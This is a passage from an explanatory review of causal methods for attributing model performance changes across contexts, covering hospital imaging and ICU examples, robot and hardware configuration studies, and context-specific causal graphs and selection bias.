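Schrouff and colleagues also used records from a Boston hospital to predict which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The source was 17,641 patients in general units, and the target was 10,442 in cardiac units. Overall accuracy was slightly higher in the target (79.7%) than in the source (78.6%), and the largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both.

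These totals do not show that the model did badly on different patients in the two types of unit. In the general units, accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was 78.8%, well below the 84.0% for the youngest adults. In the cardiac units, accuracy for the 45 to 64 group was 83.2%, slightly above that for the youngest adults.

The researchers then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise the odds across age groups in the source. This cut the accuracy gap there from 7% to 0.8%, but in the target the accuracy gap grew to 11.4% and the equalised odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The adjustment had compensated for a pattern of errors that the cardiac units did not share.

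The tests found context arrows into demographics, previous illnesses and treatments. They found none into laboratory results and vital signs, or into length of stay (p = 0.18), but this is weak evidence that those mechanisms are the same in both types of unit. Schrouff and colleagues had to match patients on thousands of treatment features, and a classifier given the features they adjusted for could predict the type of unit 87% of the time. Few patients in one type of unit therefore resembled those in the other, and the comparison depended heavily on those few. They warn that the test may have lacked power, and recommend using such tests to flag possible problems, not to certify that a mechanism is stable.

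They also describe their graphs as illustrative. The intensive-care graph omits the reason for admission, which affects almost everything else in the record and differs between general and cardiac units. This hidden common cause could make the test add a context arrow into length of stay or treatment even if patients admitted for the same reason fared the same in both types of unit.

### Dividing the change among the mechanisms

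A context arrow shows that a mechanism changed, but not how much the change matters. In an example from *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), a model predicted hospital readmission less well for heart-failure patients than for patients in general. Nearly every input had a different average in the two populations, but most contributed little to the drop in performance. Two groups of diagnoses contributed the most.

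*Why did the Model Fail?* divides the change in performance with *Shapley values*, which come from a 1953 method for sharing a team's gains among its members. Here the members are the mechanisms. For any set S of mechanisms, Val(S) is the change in performance if those mechanisms switch to their target versions and the others keep their source versions. For Hospitals 1 and 3, there are four combinations:

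| Share of blurred images | Failure mechanism | Failure rate | Val |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | Hospital 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hospital 3 | Hospital 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Hospital 1 | Hospital 3 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Hospital 3 | Hospital 3 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Separately, the two changes add 0.05 and 0.04. Together they add 0.13, because the extra blurred images also fail more often. The amount credited to each change therefore depends on which one the analyst makes first. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders:

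- more blur: (0.05 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.07
- the changed failure mechanism: (0.04 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.06

With m mechanisms, the general formula for mechanism d is

share of d = (1/m) × Σ over sets S without d of [Val(S with d added) − Val(S)] / (number of such sets of the same size as S)

The shares always add up to the total change. A mechanism gets a share of zero if it hasn't changed, or if its change never affects performance. A share can also be negative. If the analyst splits the blur into scanner mix and blur rate per scanner type, the shares are −0.006 for the scanner mix, 0.076 for the blur rates and 0.060 for the failure mechanism. The scanner mix's share is negative because Hospital 3 uses slightly fewer portable scanners than Hospital 1, which by itself would have reduced failures.

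No hospital combines Hospital 3's blur with Hospital 1's failure mechanism, so the analyst has to estimate the middle rows of the table. The method does this by reweighting source cases, with one ratio for each mechanism in S:

weight of a case = Π over mechanisms i in S of P_target(xᵢ | parents) / P_source(xᵢ | parents)

To switch only the share of blurred images, we give Hospital 1's blurred images a weight of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 and its sharp images a weight of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The reweighted failure rate is 0.2 × 2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.15. To switch only the failure mechanism, we give each failure on a blurred image a weight of 0.50 / 0.30 = 1.67 and each correct result on a blurred image a weight of 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. Sharp images keep a weight of 1, and the reweighted failure rate is 0.14.

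With complex data, two classifiers can estimate each ratio. Both predict whether a case came from the source or the target, but one uses only the variable's parents, while the other also uses the variable itself:

ratio = [P(source | parents) / P(target | parents)] × [P(target | xᵢ, parents) / P(source | xᵢ, parents)]

The method assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph and has recorded all its variables, that mechanisms can change separately, and that the source data contain every kind of case found in the target.

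### Shares and repairs

The benefit of undoing a change can differ from that change's Shapley share. If Hospital 3 hired a second reader, its failure rate would fall by 0.08, from 0.23 to 0.15. If it instead reduced its blurred images to Hospital 1's level, the rate would fall by 0.09, to 0.14. Both reductions are larger than the corresponding shares, and they add up to more than the total rise, because either repair also removes the extra failures that the two changes cause together. A manager choosing between repairs should compare these reductions rather than the Shapley shares.

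Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, object to averaging over the orders in which variables can be changed when the causal graph implies a single order. In their study of changes in online sales, where price affects the number of units sold, they change the causes first and then credit each later variable with what its own mechanism adds. For Hospital 3, this method attributes 0.05 to blur and 0.08 to the failure mechanism. In their simulations, it came closer to the true contributions than Shapley values did when both price and sales had changed.

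However, the simulations define the true contribution by the causal order, so they favour a method that follows it. Hospital 3 could have lost its second reader before or after its images became more blurred. Both ways of dividing the 0.13 are correct, and an analyst should report which one they used.

### Why the answer depends on the arrows

*Why did the Model Fail?* gives an example in which the same drop in performance has two different explanations. A model predicts y as φx, where φ is a fixed number, and its score is the average squared error. If x causes y, then y equals x plus noise. If y causes x, then x equals y plus noise. In both cases, suppose the mean of the cause moves from μ₁ to μ₂ and nothing else changes. The error then changes by

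(1 − φ)² × (μ₂² − μ₁²)

When φ = 0.5 and the mean moves from 0 to 2, the error rises by 1 whether x or y is the cause. The whole rise comes from the mechanism of whichever variable is the cause.

The same mistake is possible with the hospitals. Suppose Hospital 3 did have a second reader, so its failure rate was 0.15, as forecast. An analyst who correctly draws the arrow from blur to failure will attribute the whole increase of 0.05 to blur. If the analyst draws the arrow from failure to blur instead, failure has no recorded cause, so the analyst will attribute the whole increase to the failure mechanism.

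Counting changed mechanisms, as described earlier, would identify the right direction in this case. But without a second reader at Hospital 3, both directions require two changes, so data from these two hospitals alone can't show which is right. The analyst has to use data from other hospitals, or the knowledge that the software reads an image only after someone has taken it.

A wrong graph can also make the shares meaningless. One experiment used coloured digits and changed only how closely colour matched the label. An analysis that ignored the graph's arrows and looked at each variable separately gave colour no share, because the overall proportions of the colours stayed the same.

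### How accurate the shares are

With the correct graph, the method does fairly well on artificial data. In one test, the researchers generated pictures of faces from a graph with nine attributes, such as age and baldness, and changed between one and six of the mechanisms. They checked whether the mechanisms with the largest shares were the ones they had changed. On average, 72% to 100% of them were, depending on the number of changes. Picking six of the nine at random would get 67% right on average, so the 91% with six changes is less impressive than the perfect score with one. Some errors are unavoidable, because a changed mechanism may have no effect on accuracy.

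A more practical test used intensive-care records from American hospitals. The researchers trained a model on Midwestern patients to predict deaths, then applied it to patients in the South. They had removed many older patients from the training data, so they knew part of the reason the model would perform worse in the South. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, worsened by 0.0366. The method assigned 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age.

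The researchers then added older Midwestern patients to the training data. The new model's score in the South improved by 10.8%, more than when they retrained on Southern data alone or on the two regions combined. The method had therefore helped them find a useful repair, but they couldn't check whether 29.5% was the right share because nobody knew the true figure.

The analysis used only 250 patients from the South, which is a serious weakness because small samples can produce large errors. In a simulation where one mechanism's true share was 0.169, the typical error was about 0.18 with 1,000 cases, larger than the share itself, and about 0.04 with 50,000 cases. Zhou and colleagues also found Shapley attribution unreliable with about 30 observations, even when the graph was correct.

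### Medical scans

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied Shapley attribution to models that outline brain lesions caused by multiple sclerosis. The data were scans of 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. The graph separated how a centre acquires its images from how an annotator outlines the lesions.

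In one experiment, they trained a model on one annotator's outlines and tested it against another's. In the other experiment, they trained a model on data from three centres and tested it on data from the fourth. They measured performance by the Dice score, which is 100% when two outlines overlap perfectly and 0% when they don't overlap. The figures after the ± signs show the spread of the results.

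| What the researchers changed | Drop assigned to annotation | Drop assigned to image acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| Imaging centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

On average, the larger share went to the mechanism the researchers had meant to change. This suggests that a hospital with a different annotation policy should first agree on a standard for outlines, and one with different scanners should first try to make the images more alike. But the spreads are larger than the averages, so the split could be quite different for a particular pair of annotators or centres. The estimated effects for individual pairs of annotators reached 52.6%.

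Changing only the annotator should not change the images, so the 1.6% assigned to acquisition needs an explanation. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that annotators may have outlined different sets of cases or changed their habits over time. The 1.6% could also be estimation error, because the weights depend on a classifier that tells contexts apart, and with 53 patients such a classifier can easily memorise individual scans. Nearly perfect separation, as in the chest X-rays of Zech and colleagues, is also a problem because it means that the contexts share few comparable images.

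Gordaliza and colleagues added safeguards against memorisation, but they had not yet checked the shares against data with a known answer.

### Telling changed patients from changed records

Attribution can point to blur without explaining why more images count as blurred. Patients may be moving more, or the image-transfer system may be compressing the files. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives a fictional example of two hospitals whose monitors produce different readings for the same patient, so the relationship between vital signs and sepsis differs between them. A statistical description of the shift doesn't show that the monitors caused it.

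Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose extending the causal graph to cover the whole system around a model. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave and sends them promotions. The search for a cause has three stages:

1. Find the subsystem where the change began: the data pipeline, the model or the application that uses its predictions.
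2. Look inside that subsystem for a fault, such as an error in reading the activity logs.
3. If there is no internal explanation, look for one in the outside world, such as a service outage that made customers less active.

At each stage, an attribution method such as Shapley values shows where to look next. The search can end without an answer if neither a known fault nor a known outside cause explains the change. The proposal has no experimental results and would require detailed records of every step from raw data to decision. For a hospital, the map would include the second reader, which a graph of scanner type, blur and failure leaves out.

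The same team tested a related idea in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), this time to estimate a model's performance before labels arrive. In the customer example, labels took 37 days. A fall in recorded activity can mean that customers are using the service less, in which case more of them will leave, or that the database has failed to match customers to their activity and filled the gaps with zeros.

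Reweighting the source data, as the transport formula does, works only if the first explanation is correct. When customers really had become less active, reweighting estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies the customers who leave, to within 0.01 on average. Assuming no change gave an error of 0.12. When activity data was missing from half the records, reweighting had an error of 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change.

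The researchers reproduce the fault in the labelled source data by deleting the same kind of information, then reweight using only the features the fault didn't affect. They tested this on 12 tabular datasets with simulated missing values. The average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. In these tests, the method used information about which faults had occurred, which would often be unavailable in practice.

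Even so, in a 12-week trial on the customer data, it missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The researchers don't know what caused the drop, which also occurred without the faults they had added. As with the missing second reader, the available records did not show the change before the labels arrived.

### What the result means for the next hospital

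Suppose Hospital 5 is considering the software. It has no second reader either, and 10% of its images are blurred. If its failure mechanism is the same as Hospital 3's, its failure rate will be 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095, slightly below Hospital 1's. Compared with Hospital 1, less blur lowers the rate by 0.035 and the changed failure mechanism raises it by 0.03.

The mechanism's share was 0.06 at Hospital 3, so it has halved even though the mechanism is the same. A share describes one pair of contexts and depends on everything else that differs between them. The failure probabilities on blurred images, 0.30 at Hospital 1 and 0.50 at Hospital 3, are more useful for a new forecast.

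Attribution also can't identify the reason for the change. Hospital 3 lacks a second reader, but it may also differ from Hospital 1 in grading policy and staff training, and any of these differences could have raised the failure probability from 0.30 to 0.50. If strict grading was the reason, a hospital with lenient graders and no second reader might still have a failure rate of 0.30. Data from several hospitals with different combinations of these features would help separate the explanations.

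A recorded feature can also mean different things in different places. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for finding groups of people for whom a model has become much less accurate. When used to compare an academic hospital with a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay, the method identified patients with many emergency visits as such a group. Patients at the two hospitals use emergency departments for very different reasons, so the same number of visits can indicate different health problems.

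The dermatology results are another reason for caution, since the changes found in Colombia would have been a poor guide to those in Australia. Hospital 5 should use Hospital 3's result as a list of things to check. It should ask about second readers and grading before deployment, and then label some blurred images to see whether its failure probability is closer to 0.30 or 0.50. This takes about 60 blurred images, and since a tenth of its images are blurred, it would need to collect about 600 in total.

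## Reusing a graph of failure causes on a different robot

Engineers testing a robot can choose its settings, run it hundreds of times and see which choices make it fail, whereas the hospitals in the earlier sections could only record which images happened to be blurred. In *CARE*, Hossen, Kharade and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on one robot and used the resulting causal graph to diagnose failures on another. The source context was a simulated Husky, a wheeled ground robot, and the target context was a physical Turtlebot 3, which is much smaller. Both robots navigate with an open-source software package that has more than 220 settings.

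### From 400 missions to a ranked list of causes

Each mission sent the simulated Husky to five locations, past obstacles and through narrow gaps whose positions it didn't know in advance. A mission succeeded only if the robot reached all five. The researchers ran 400 missions with randomly chosen settings. They recorded mission success, energy use and intermediate measurements such as the distance travelled and the number of times the robot replanned its route. The analysis then had four steps:

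1. Link every pair of variables, then remove the links that engineers know to be impossible. One setting can't cause another, and mission success can't cause a setting.
2. Run an algorithm called FCI (fast causal inference). It works like the algorithm described earlier for pooled data, but also allows for hidden common causes.
3. Resolve the links that FCI leaves ambiguous. If a sufficiently simple hidden variable could explain a link, treat that variable as a hidden common cause. Otherwise, choose the direction that leaves less unexplained randomness.
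4. Trace every path from a setting to energy use or mission success, and rank the paths by their effect.

The effect of a single link is the average change in one variable when somebody sets the other to different values. The score of a path with K links is

path score = (1/K) × Σ over the links of each link's average effect

This average is a rough measure. If effects are linear, a setting's effect along a path is the product of the links' effects, and the average can rank paths differently. For example, a path with link effects of 10 and 0.01 averages about 5, while one with effects of 1 and 1 averages 1. But changing the setting at the start of the path by one unit moves the outcome by 0.1 along the first path and by 1 along the second.

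### Results on the two robots

To check the ranking, Hossen and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of three ranks, changing only two settings from that rank. The settings ranked highest for energy use determine how strongly the robot avoids obstacles and how strongly it heads for its goal. Changing them produced the largest variance in energy use (24.3, compared with 13.8 and 7.3 for the two lower ranks). The order was the same on a physical Husky (64.4, 26.6 and 12.4).

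However, the size of the variance also depends on how far the researchers moved each setting. The paper lists a range of 0.01 to 0.05 for the obstacle setting in the original missions, but 0.01 to 2 in this check. The lower-ranked settings stayed much closer to their original ranges, so the check favoured the top-ranked setting.

A more direct test used 20 faults with known causes. Ten were failed missions and ten were cases of extreme energy use, and each had two to four causes among the settings. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers established these causes.

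On the simulated Husky, the method identified causes with 95% accuracy. When the researchers reused the Husky graph on the Turtlebot 3, accuracy was 8% lower. Precision, the share of identified causes that were real, fell by 4%, and recall, the share of real causes that the method identified, fell by 6%. The method also estimated the size of effects less accurately on the Turtlebot, but its errors shrank as the researchers added data from that robot and updated the graph.

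These losses are small, but they come from a small test. Twenty faults with two to four causes each have at most 80 causes in total, so a 6% loss of recall means at most about five missed causes. The 95% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy counts every harmless setting that the method leaves out as a correct answer. If three of 30 settings caused a fault, a method that named no causes would score 90%.

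Hossen and colleagues also compared CARE with Cooperative Bug Isolation (CBI), a debugging method that ranks possible causes by their correlation with failure. Across both robots, CARE's accuracy was 27% higher, and it returned 13 false causes, compared with 116 for CBI.

One of CBI's incorrect results was that failures in route planning make a mission more likely to succeed. In the raw data, missions with more planning failures succeeded more often. But among missions whose routes had similar obstacle costs (a measure of how obstructed a route is), those with more planning failures succeeded less often. Obstacle cost affected both planning failures and mission success, which produced the misleading correlation.

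### A test of persistence

CARE learned its graph from a single context, where invariant causal prediction would have identified no causes. CARE could identify some because the researchers chose the settings at random, so no hidden common cause could link a setting to failure.

The Turtlebot experiment therefore tests whether known causes persist on a new robot. It doesn't show that comparing robots is a good way to find causes. A hospital can't use CARE's method of finding causes because it can't blur images at random to see what happens, but it could still learn something from how well the causes persisted on the new robot.

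Random settings also make the comparison with CBI harder to interpret. A correlation between a setting and success should mislead only by chance, unlike one between planning failures and success, because planning failures weren't assigned at random. Some of CBI's false causes may therefore reflect how it handles small samples. CARE also had an advantage because it was told which links were impossible.

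The two robots also ran the same kind of navigation software, so a setting such as the obstacle weight entered the same calculation on both. Their missions were similar, with five locations and narrow passages. As with the X-ray software, part of the failure mechanism stayed the same because the code was the same.

Newer robots often run on large models trained on data from many machines, and such a model may share few settings with the robot it is moved to. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) recommends recording the cause of each failure when a model moves to a new body. A gripper may slip even though the model predicted the right motion, or the model's commands may not match the speed of the new robot's controller. A failure rate alone doesn't show whether engineers should improve the model or its connection to the robot.

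### Moving software between computers

CARE grew out of work on computer performance, where a "fault" is usually a slow or power-hungry configuration. *Unicorn* (Iqbal, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer who moved a scene-detection program to a faster NVIDIA board and saw its speed drop from 17 frames per second to 4. It took two days of discussion on a forum to trace the problem to a compiler option and four hardware settings. The paper's method, also called Unicorn, took 22 minutes to find a fix that raised the speed to 28 frames per second.

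Unicorn learns a graph with FCI and updates it as it measures new configurations. In one test, the researchers learned a graph of energy faults in an image-recognition program on one board (Xavier) and reused it on another (TX2). With only 25 new measurements from the TX2, Unicorn performed about as well as when they reran the whole analysis there, and it took about 20 minutes instead of 36.

The best settings carried over less well. When the researchers tuned the program for 5,000 images and then gave it 10,000, the old settings reduced processing time by only 12% compared with the defaults. *Distilled Lifelong Self-Adaptation for Configurable Systems* (2025) also reports mixed results in other software, where the best configurations overlap strongly for some workloads but differ significantly for others, even within the same program.

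Iqbal and colleagues also argue that causal models are more stable than ordinary regressions. Between the two boards, a regression's coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.49 for the causal model. But the reported p-values are 0.73 and 0.76, so neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

*CAMEO* (Iqbal, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer example of why causes might transfer better than correlations. When the processor completed more instructions per cycle, an object-detection program took longer on the TX2 but less time on the Xavier, which has four times as much memory. The effect of swappiness, a memory setting that controls how readily the system moves data from memory to disk, had the same direction on both boards. A causal regression trained on the TX2 had an error of 11.2% on the Xavier, about half that of two ordinary methods (22.4% and 25.6%).

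The graphs for the two boards overlapped a good deal, but each had some arrows the other lacked. CAMEO therefore keeps only the part of the source graph around the most influential variables, and learns a separate graph from a few measurements in the target. It combines the two to decide which configuration to try next.

Iqbal and colleagues compared CAMEO with other methods after changes to the hardware, software, workload and how the system was spread across machines. The table shows how far each method's best configuration was from the best known one, averaged over these changes.

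| Method | What it reuses from the source | Error in processing time | Error in energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResTune, without its transfer step | Nothing | 48.8% | 191.1% |
| Unicorn | The whole causal graph | 55.5% | 179.9% |
| ResTune | Statistical models | 29.2% | 81.2% |
| CAMEO | The most influential part of the graph | 7.8% | 14.4% |

Reusing the whole causal graph was slightly worse for processing time than starting from nothing, and much worse than reusing ordinary statistical models. According to Iqbal and colleagues, Unicorn first had to unlearn whatever was specific to the source. A causal graph evidently does not guarantee good transfer, and what is reused matters a great deal. ResTune also slightly outperformed CAMEO when a database's workload changed from only reads to an equal mix of reads and updates, which left the source and target data fairly similar.

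### From simulators to physical robots

In *CURE*, Hossen, Kharade and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to tuning robots. They first showed that the best settings don't carry over from simulation to reality. The settings that minimised a simulated Turtlebot's energy use made the physical one use 2.57 times as much. Simulators simplify the world, and the researchers warn that a setting can even have opposite effects in the two.

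The list of settings that matter transferred better. CURE learns a graph from 1,000 simulated missions, picks the settings with the largest effects, and searches only among those on the physical robot. With a graph from the simulated Husky, it found better trade-offs between energy use and position error on a physical Turtlebot than a search over all settings did. Compared with a fairer baseline, which also picked settings from source data but used regression, CURE had 28% fewer failed tasks and 48% fewer safety violations.

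CURE's advantage over the full search was larger when both the robot and the setting (simulated or physical) changed than when only the setting changed, from simulation to reality. Hossen and colleagues conclude that CURE does relatively better as changes become more severe. Differences between the test environments seem a likelier explanation, because a more severe change can't harm the full search, which uses no source data.

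In *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026) reuse the whole graph and update only its probabilities. They learned the graph from a simulation of a robot moving through a conference. In this graph, time and place affect how crowded an area is, crowds and obstacles affect the robot's speed, and speed affects battery use. They then put the graph on a physical TIAGo robot and re-estimated the graph's probabilities from two minutes of data in each of two scenarios, with 20 volunteers acting as the crowd. They estimate that learning a new graph would have required about two hours of data.

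The robot reached every waypoint in both scenarios by taking longer routes around the crowds. A standard planner that chose the shortest route reached only three of nine waypoints in one scenario and two of six in the other. This shows the approach can work on a real robot, but the standard planner had no forecast of where people would gather. A simple map of average crowding, made from the same two minutes of data, might have worked as well.

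Castri and colleagues assumed that the graph was the same in simulation and reality, and did not test this by learning a second graph. They expect the assumption to fail if an unrecorded factor such as battery temperature matters, or if people deliberately block the robot. They leave repeated trials in varied real settings for future work. *Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (2026), a review, finds similar limits across its field, where many studies rely on small benchmarks or simulations and most methods depend heavily on a correct graph.

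### Whether the same robot would give the same graph twice

In *Shaky Structures*, Hulse, Eisty and Menzies (2025) tested how stable learned graphs are, using FCI and three other algorithms on 23 software datasets. They measured the overlap between two graphs as the number of arrows both share divided by the number that appear in either. If two graphs have 20 arrows each and share 10, the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

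With one of the algorithms, the overlap between the graphs for successive releases of the same program was nearly always below 0.5. Between graphs for different programs, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.37. The graph for one release of a program called Ant showed longer code causing bugs, while the graph for an earlier release showed bugs causing longer code. Removing just 10% of the data could also produce a very different graph.

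CARE's graph is probably more stable than these graphs. Its constraints rule out any arrow from a failure back to a setting, and its settings were chosen at random, whereas most of the datasets that Hulse and colleagues used describe existing code. But 400 missions is not a large sample, and many of their datasets were about the same size.

Their results also complicate the comparisons between platforms in CAMEO and CURE. Graphs from two robots would differ somewhat even if the robots had the same causes of failure. Engineers could measure this background difference by running two batches of missions on one robot and learning a graph from each. If the graphs from two robots differ no more than these do, the arrows that appear in only one robot's graph may be sampling noise.

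## When the causal graph itself differs between contexts

Two learned graphs can differ because of sampling noise or because the contexts have different causal structures. Most of the methods described so far assume that the source and target have the same arrows and differ only in the numbers attached to them.

### Changed strengths and changed arrows

Blurred images lead to failure 30% of the time at Hospital 1 and 50% of the time at Hospital 3, which has no second reader. Blur affects failure at both hospitals, so both causal graphs have an arrow from blur to failure, and only the strength of the effect differs.

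An arrow can also disappear. Suppose Hospital 6 runs a program that sharpens blurred images before the X-ray software reads them, and the software fails on 5% of images whether or not they were blurred. Then the hospital's graph has no arrow from blur to failure.

A new arrow can appear when a context has an extra step. If Hospital 1's second reader misses more errors on busy days, its graph has an arrow from workload to failure. Hospital 3 has busy days too, but no second reader, so its graph lacks this arrow. If a company has staff check its chatbot's answers in only one region, a staff shortage can likewise cause failures only in that region.

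Finally, an arrow can reverse. At one hospital, doctors mark some cases as urgent, and the software reads those in a faster, less accurate mode, so the mark affects failure. At another, the software reads every image first, and its result determines which cases get the mark. If the software misses a case of pneumonia, the case goes unmarked, so failure affects the mark. The mark helps predict failure at both hospitals, but changing which cases get it would prevent failures only at the first.

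Whether a difference counts as a changed strength or a changed arrow depends on which variables the analyst records. For example, losing the second reader changes the strength of an arrow in a graph of scanner type, blur and failure, but removes an arrow if the graph also includes workload.

### What pooled data hide

Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, use a simple model of an arrow that exists in only one context:

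Y = 1(R) × g(X) + noise

Here R identifies the context, and 1(R) equals 1 when R = 1 and 0 when R = 0. Y depends on X through the function g when R = 1 and is only noise when R = 0, so only the *context-specific graph* for R = 1 has an arrow from X to Y. The union graph covers both contexts, so it includes the arrow.

Suppose an analyst pools equal numbers of images from Hospitals 1 and 6, with 20% blurred at each:

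| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 6 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure among blurred images | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| Failure among sharp images | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the pooled rates, blur appears to have a moderate effect, which is true of neither hospital. Adding a column for the hospital helps only partly. A discovery algorithm would then draw arrows into failure from both blur and the hospital column, but it would draw the same graph if blur had half its usual effect at Hospital 6 instead of none.

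Even the context arrow can be hard to detect. Günther and colleagues give an example in which g(X) = X, and X and the noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. Y then has mean 0 in both contexts, and only its variance differs (2 when R = 1, and 1 when R = 0). A test for correlation between R and Y will not detect this difference, no matter how large the sample.

### Contexts that are effects

Learning a separate graph from each context's data is a reasonable remedy when the variables in the graph can't affect the context, as when the context is a hospital's name. Günther and colleagues show that it can produce false links when they do. In their climate example, the context is whether the soil is wet or dry, which depends on rainfall and on the heat that evaporating water carries away. Using only the dry-soil data would produce a spurious correlation between rainfall and this heat loss.

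For example, suppose researchers toss two fair coins, X and T, for each of many sites, and study a site only if at least one coin shows heads (1). This excludes only one of the four equally likely results, X = 0, T = 0.

- If T = 1, X can still be 0 or 1, so P(X=1 | T=1) = 1/2.
- If T = 0, X must be 1, so P(X=1 | T=0) = 1.

The coins are independent across all sites but dependent among the sites in the study. This is *selection bias*.

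The same thing happens when a developer reports results only from sites where its system did well. Suppose half of all hospitals have new scanners and, independently, half have experienced technicians. The failure rate is 0.05 with both advantages, 0.10 with one and 0.30 with neither. If the developer leaves out hospitals with failure rates above 0.20, every reported hospital without experienced technicians has new scanners.

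| Average failure rate | All hospitals | Hospitals in the report |
|---|---|---|
| New scanners | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Old scanners | 0.20 | 0.10 |

New scanners reduce the failure rate by 12.5 percentage points, but they seem to reduce it by only 2.5. An analyst who records both variables will get the right failure rate for each combination in the report but have no data on hospitals with neither advantage.

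Selecting cases by whether they failed can distort even those rates. Suppose Hospital 1 archives all its failures but only half its correct results. In its archive, the failure rate is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) = 0.46 on blurred images and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475) = 0.095 on sharp ones. If Hospital 2 archives everything, its rates remain 0.30 and 0.05. A test would then find an arrow from context to failure, although the mechanism is the same at both hospitals.

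In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study this problem for models that serve several groups of people. An ideal model trained on selected data still gives correct probabilities in the full population if selection is independent of the outcome given the model's inputs. This condition fails when selection depends directly on the outcome, as in Hospital 1's archive. Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparisons between groups and conditional independence tests may then be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how selection worked.

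Newer discovery methods address parts of the problem. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) notes that the pooling framework of Mooij and colleagues allows for hidden common causes but doesn't explicitly account for selection bias. Its own method does, but assumes that nothing in the system affects the context. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) presents an algorithm that looks only for the direct causes and effects of one chosen variable, such as failure. The algorithm allows for hidden common causes and selection bias, and provably finds everything about that variable that learning the whole graph would reveal. Neither method can provide the failure rate for a type of hospital that the developer left out.

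### Arrows that only seem to be absent

An arrow can also seem absent in one context because the data there don't include the values of the cause that change the effect. Suppose a chatbot fails in 2% of conversations with up to 50 messages and 20% of longer ones. Long conversations are common in a programming tool, but in a customer-service window only one in 10,000 is that long. A sample of 5,000 customer-service conversations would probably contain no long ones, so the data wouldn't show that length matters. But the chatbot is the same in both places, and longer conversations would make it fail more often in customer service too.

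In an example from Günther and colleagues, Y = max(T, T₀) + noise, so Y depends on T only when T is above the threshold T₀. In a context where T almost never exceeds T₀, the two variables look independent. Günther and colleagues call this the *support problem*.

They define two kinds of context-specific graph to distinguish this case from a truly missing arrow. The *descriptive graph* contains the arrows that have an effect over the range of values found in that context. The *physical graph* contains the arrows that would have an effect in that context if its variables could take values from the combined range of all contexts.

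| Arrow | Context | Descriptive graph | Physical graph | Union graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur → failure | Hospital 6, which sharpens images first | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Conversation length → failure | Customer-service window | Absent | Present | Present |

The descriptive graph is enough to forecast failures as long as customer-service conversations stay short. A company that wants the chatbot to handle longer enquiries needs the physical graph, which it can't learn from short conversations. It must use data from the programming tool or test the chatbot on long conversations.

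### An algorithm that chooses which data to use

Günther and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids false links from selection while still finding arrows that exist in only some contexts. It modifies PC, a standard algorithm of the link-deleting kind described earlier. The change concerns which data each independence test uses:

- If a test doesn't take the context as given, it uses the pooled data.
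- If it does, it uses only data from the context whose graph the algorithm is learning.

For example, suppose an AI assistant has an ordinary mode (R=0) and a document mode (R=1). It is more likely to use document mode for paying users (X) and for long files (T), which are unrelated to each other. Long files cause failures (Y) only in document mode. The important tests are:

1. X and T are independent in the pooled data, so the algorithm deletes the link between them in both graphs. The document-mode data alone would have produced a false link, as with the coins.
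2. Given the mode, T and Y are independent in ordinary mode but not in document mode. The algorithm deletes this link from the ordinary-mode graph only.
3. Given the mode and the file length, X and Y are independent in both modes, so the algorithm deletes the link in both graphs.

This works because a context can physically add or remove arrows only into variables it affects, while selection bias creates false links among variables that affect the context. If no loops involve the context, no variable can both affect it and be affected by it.

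The algorithm assumes that the analyst has recorded the context, that there are no hidden common causes, and that a version of faithfulness holds. An arrow may point in opposite directions in different contexts, but longer loops across contexts can cause errors. The algorithm also assumes that the support problem is absent, so the descriptive and physical graphs are the same. Günther and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and with error-free tests, the algorithm finds the correct links for every context.

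If the support problem occurs, the algorithm still removes every arrow that is physically absent, but it may also remove arrows that are physically present but inactive in that context's range. A missing arrow in its output therefore means only that no effect appears in the data from that context.

In simulations with eight variables, Günther and colleagues compared their algorithm with learning from each context separately, learning from pooled data, and keeping only the links that both of these methods found. When they specified which variables the context affects, their algorithm drew fewer false links than learning from each context separately and performed best overall. Without this information, it drew considerably more false links and did not clearly outperform the simpler methods. Günther and colleagues attribute this largely to tests that can't detect context arrows like the one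 that changes only a variance. A more flexible test reduced false links for all the methods.

For the AI assistant, engineers could probably supply the missing information, because they know which steps depend on the mode. They are less likely to know everything that differs between two hospitals.

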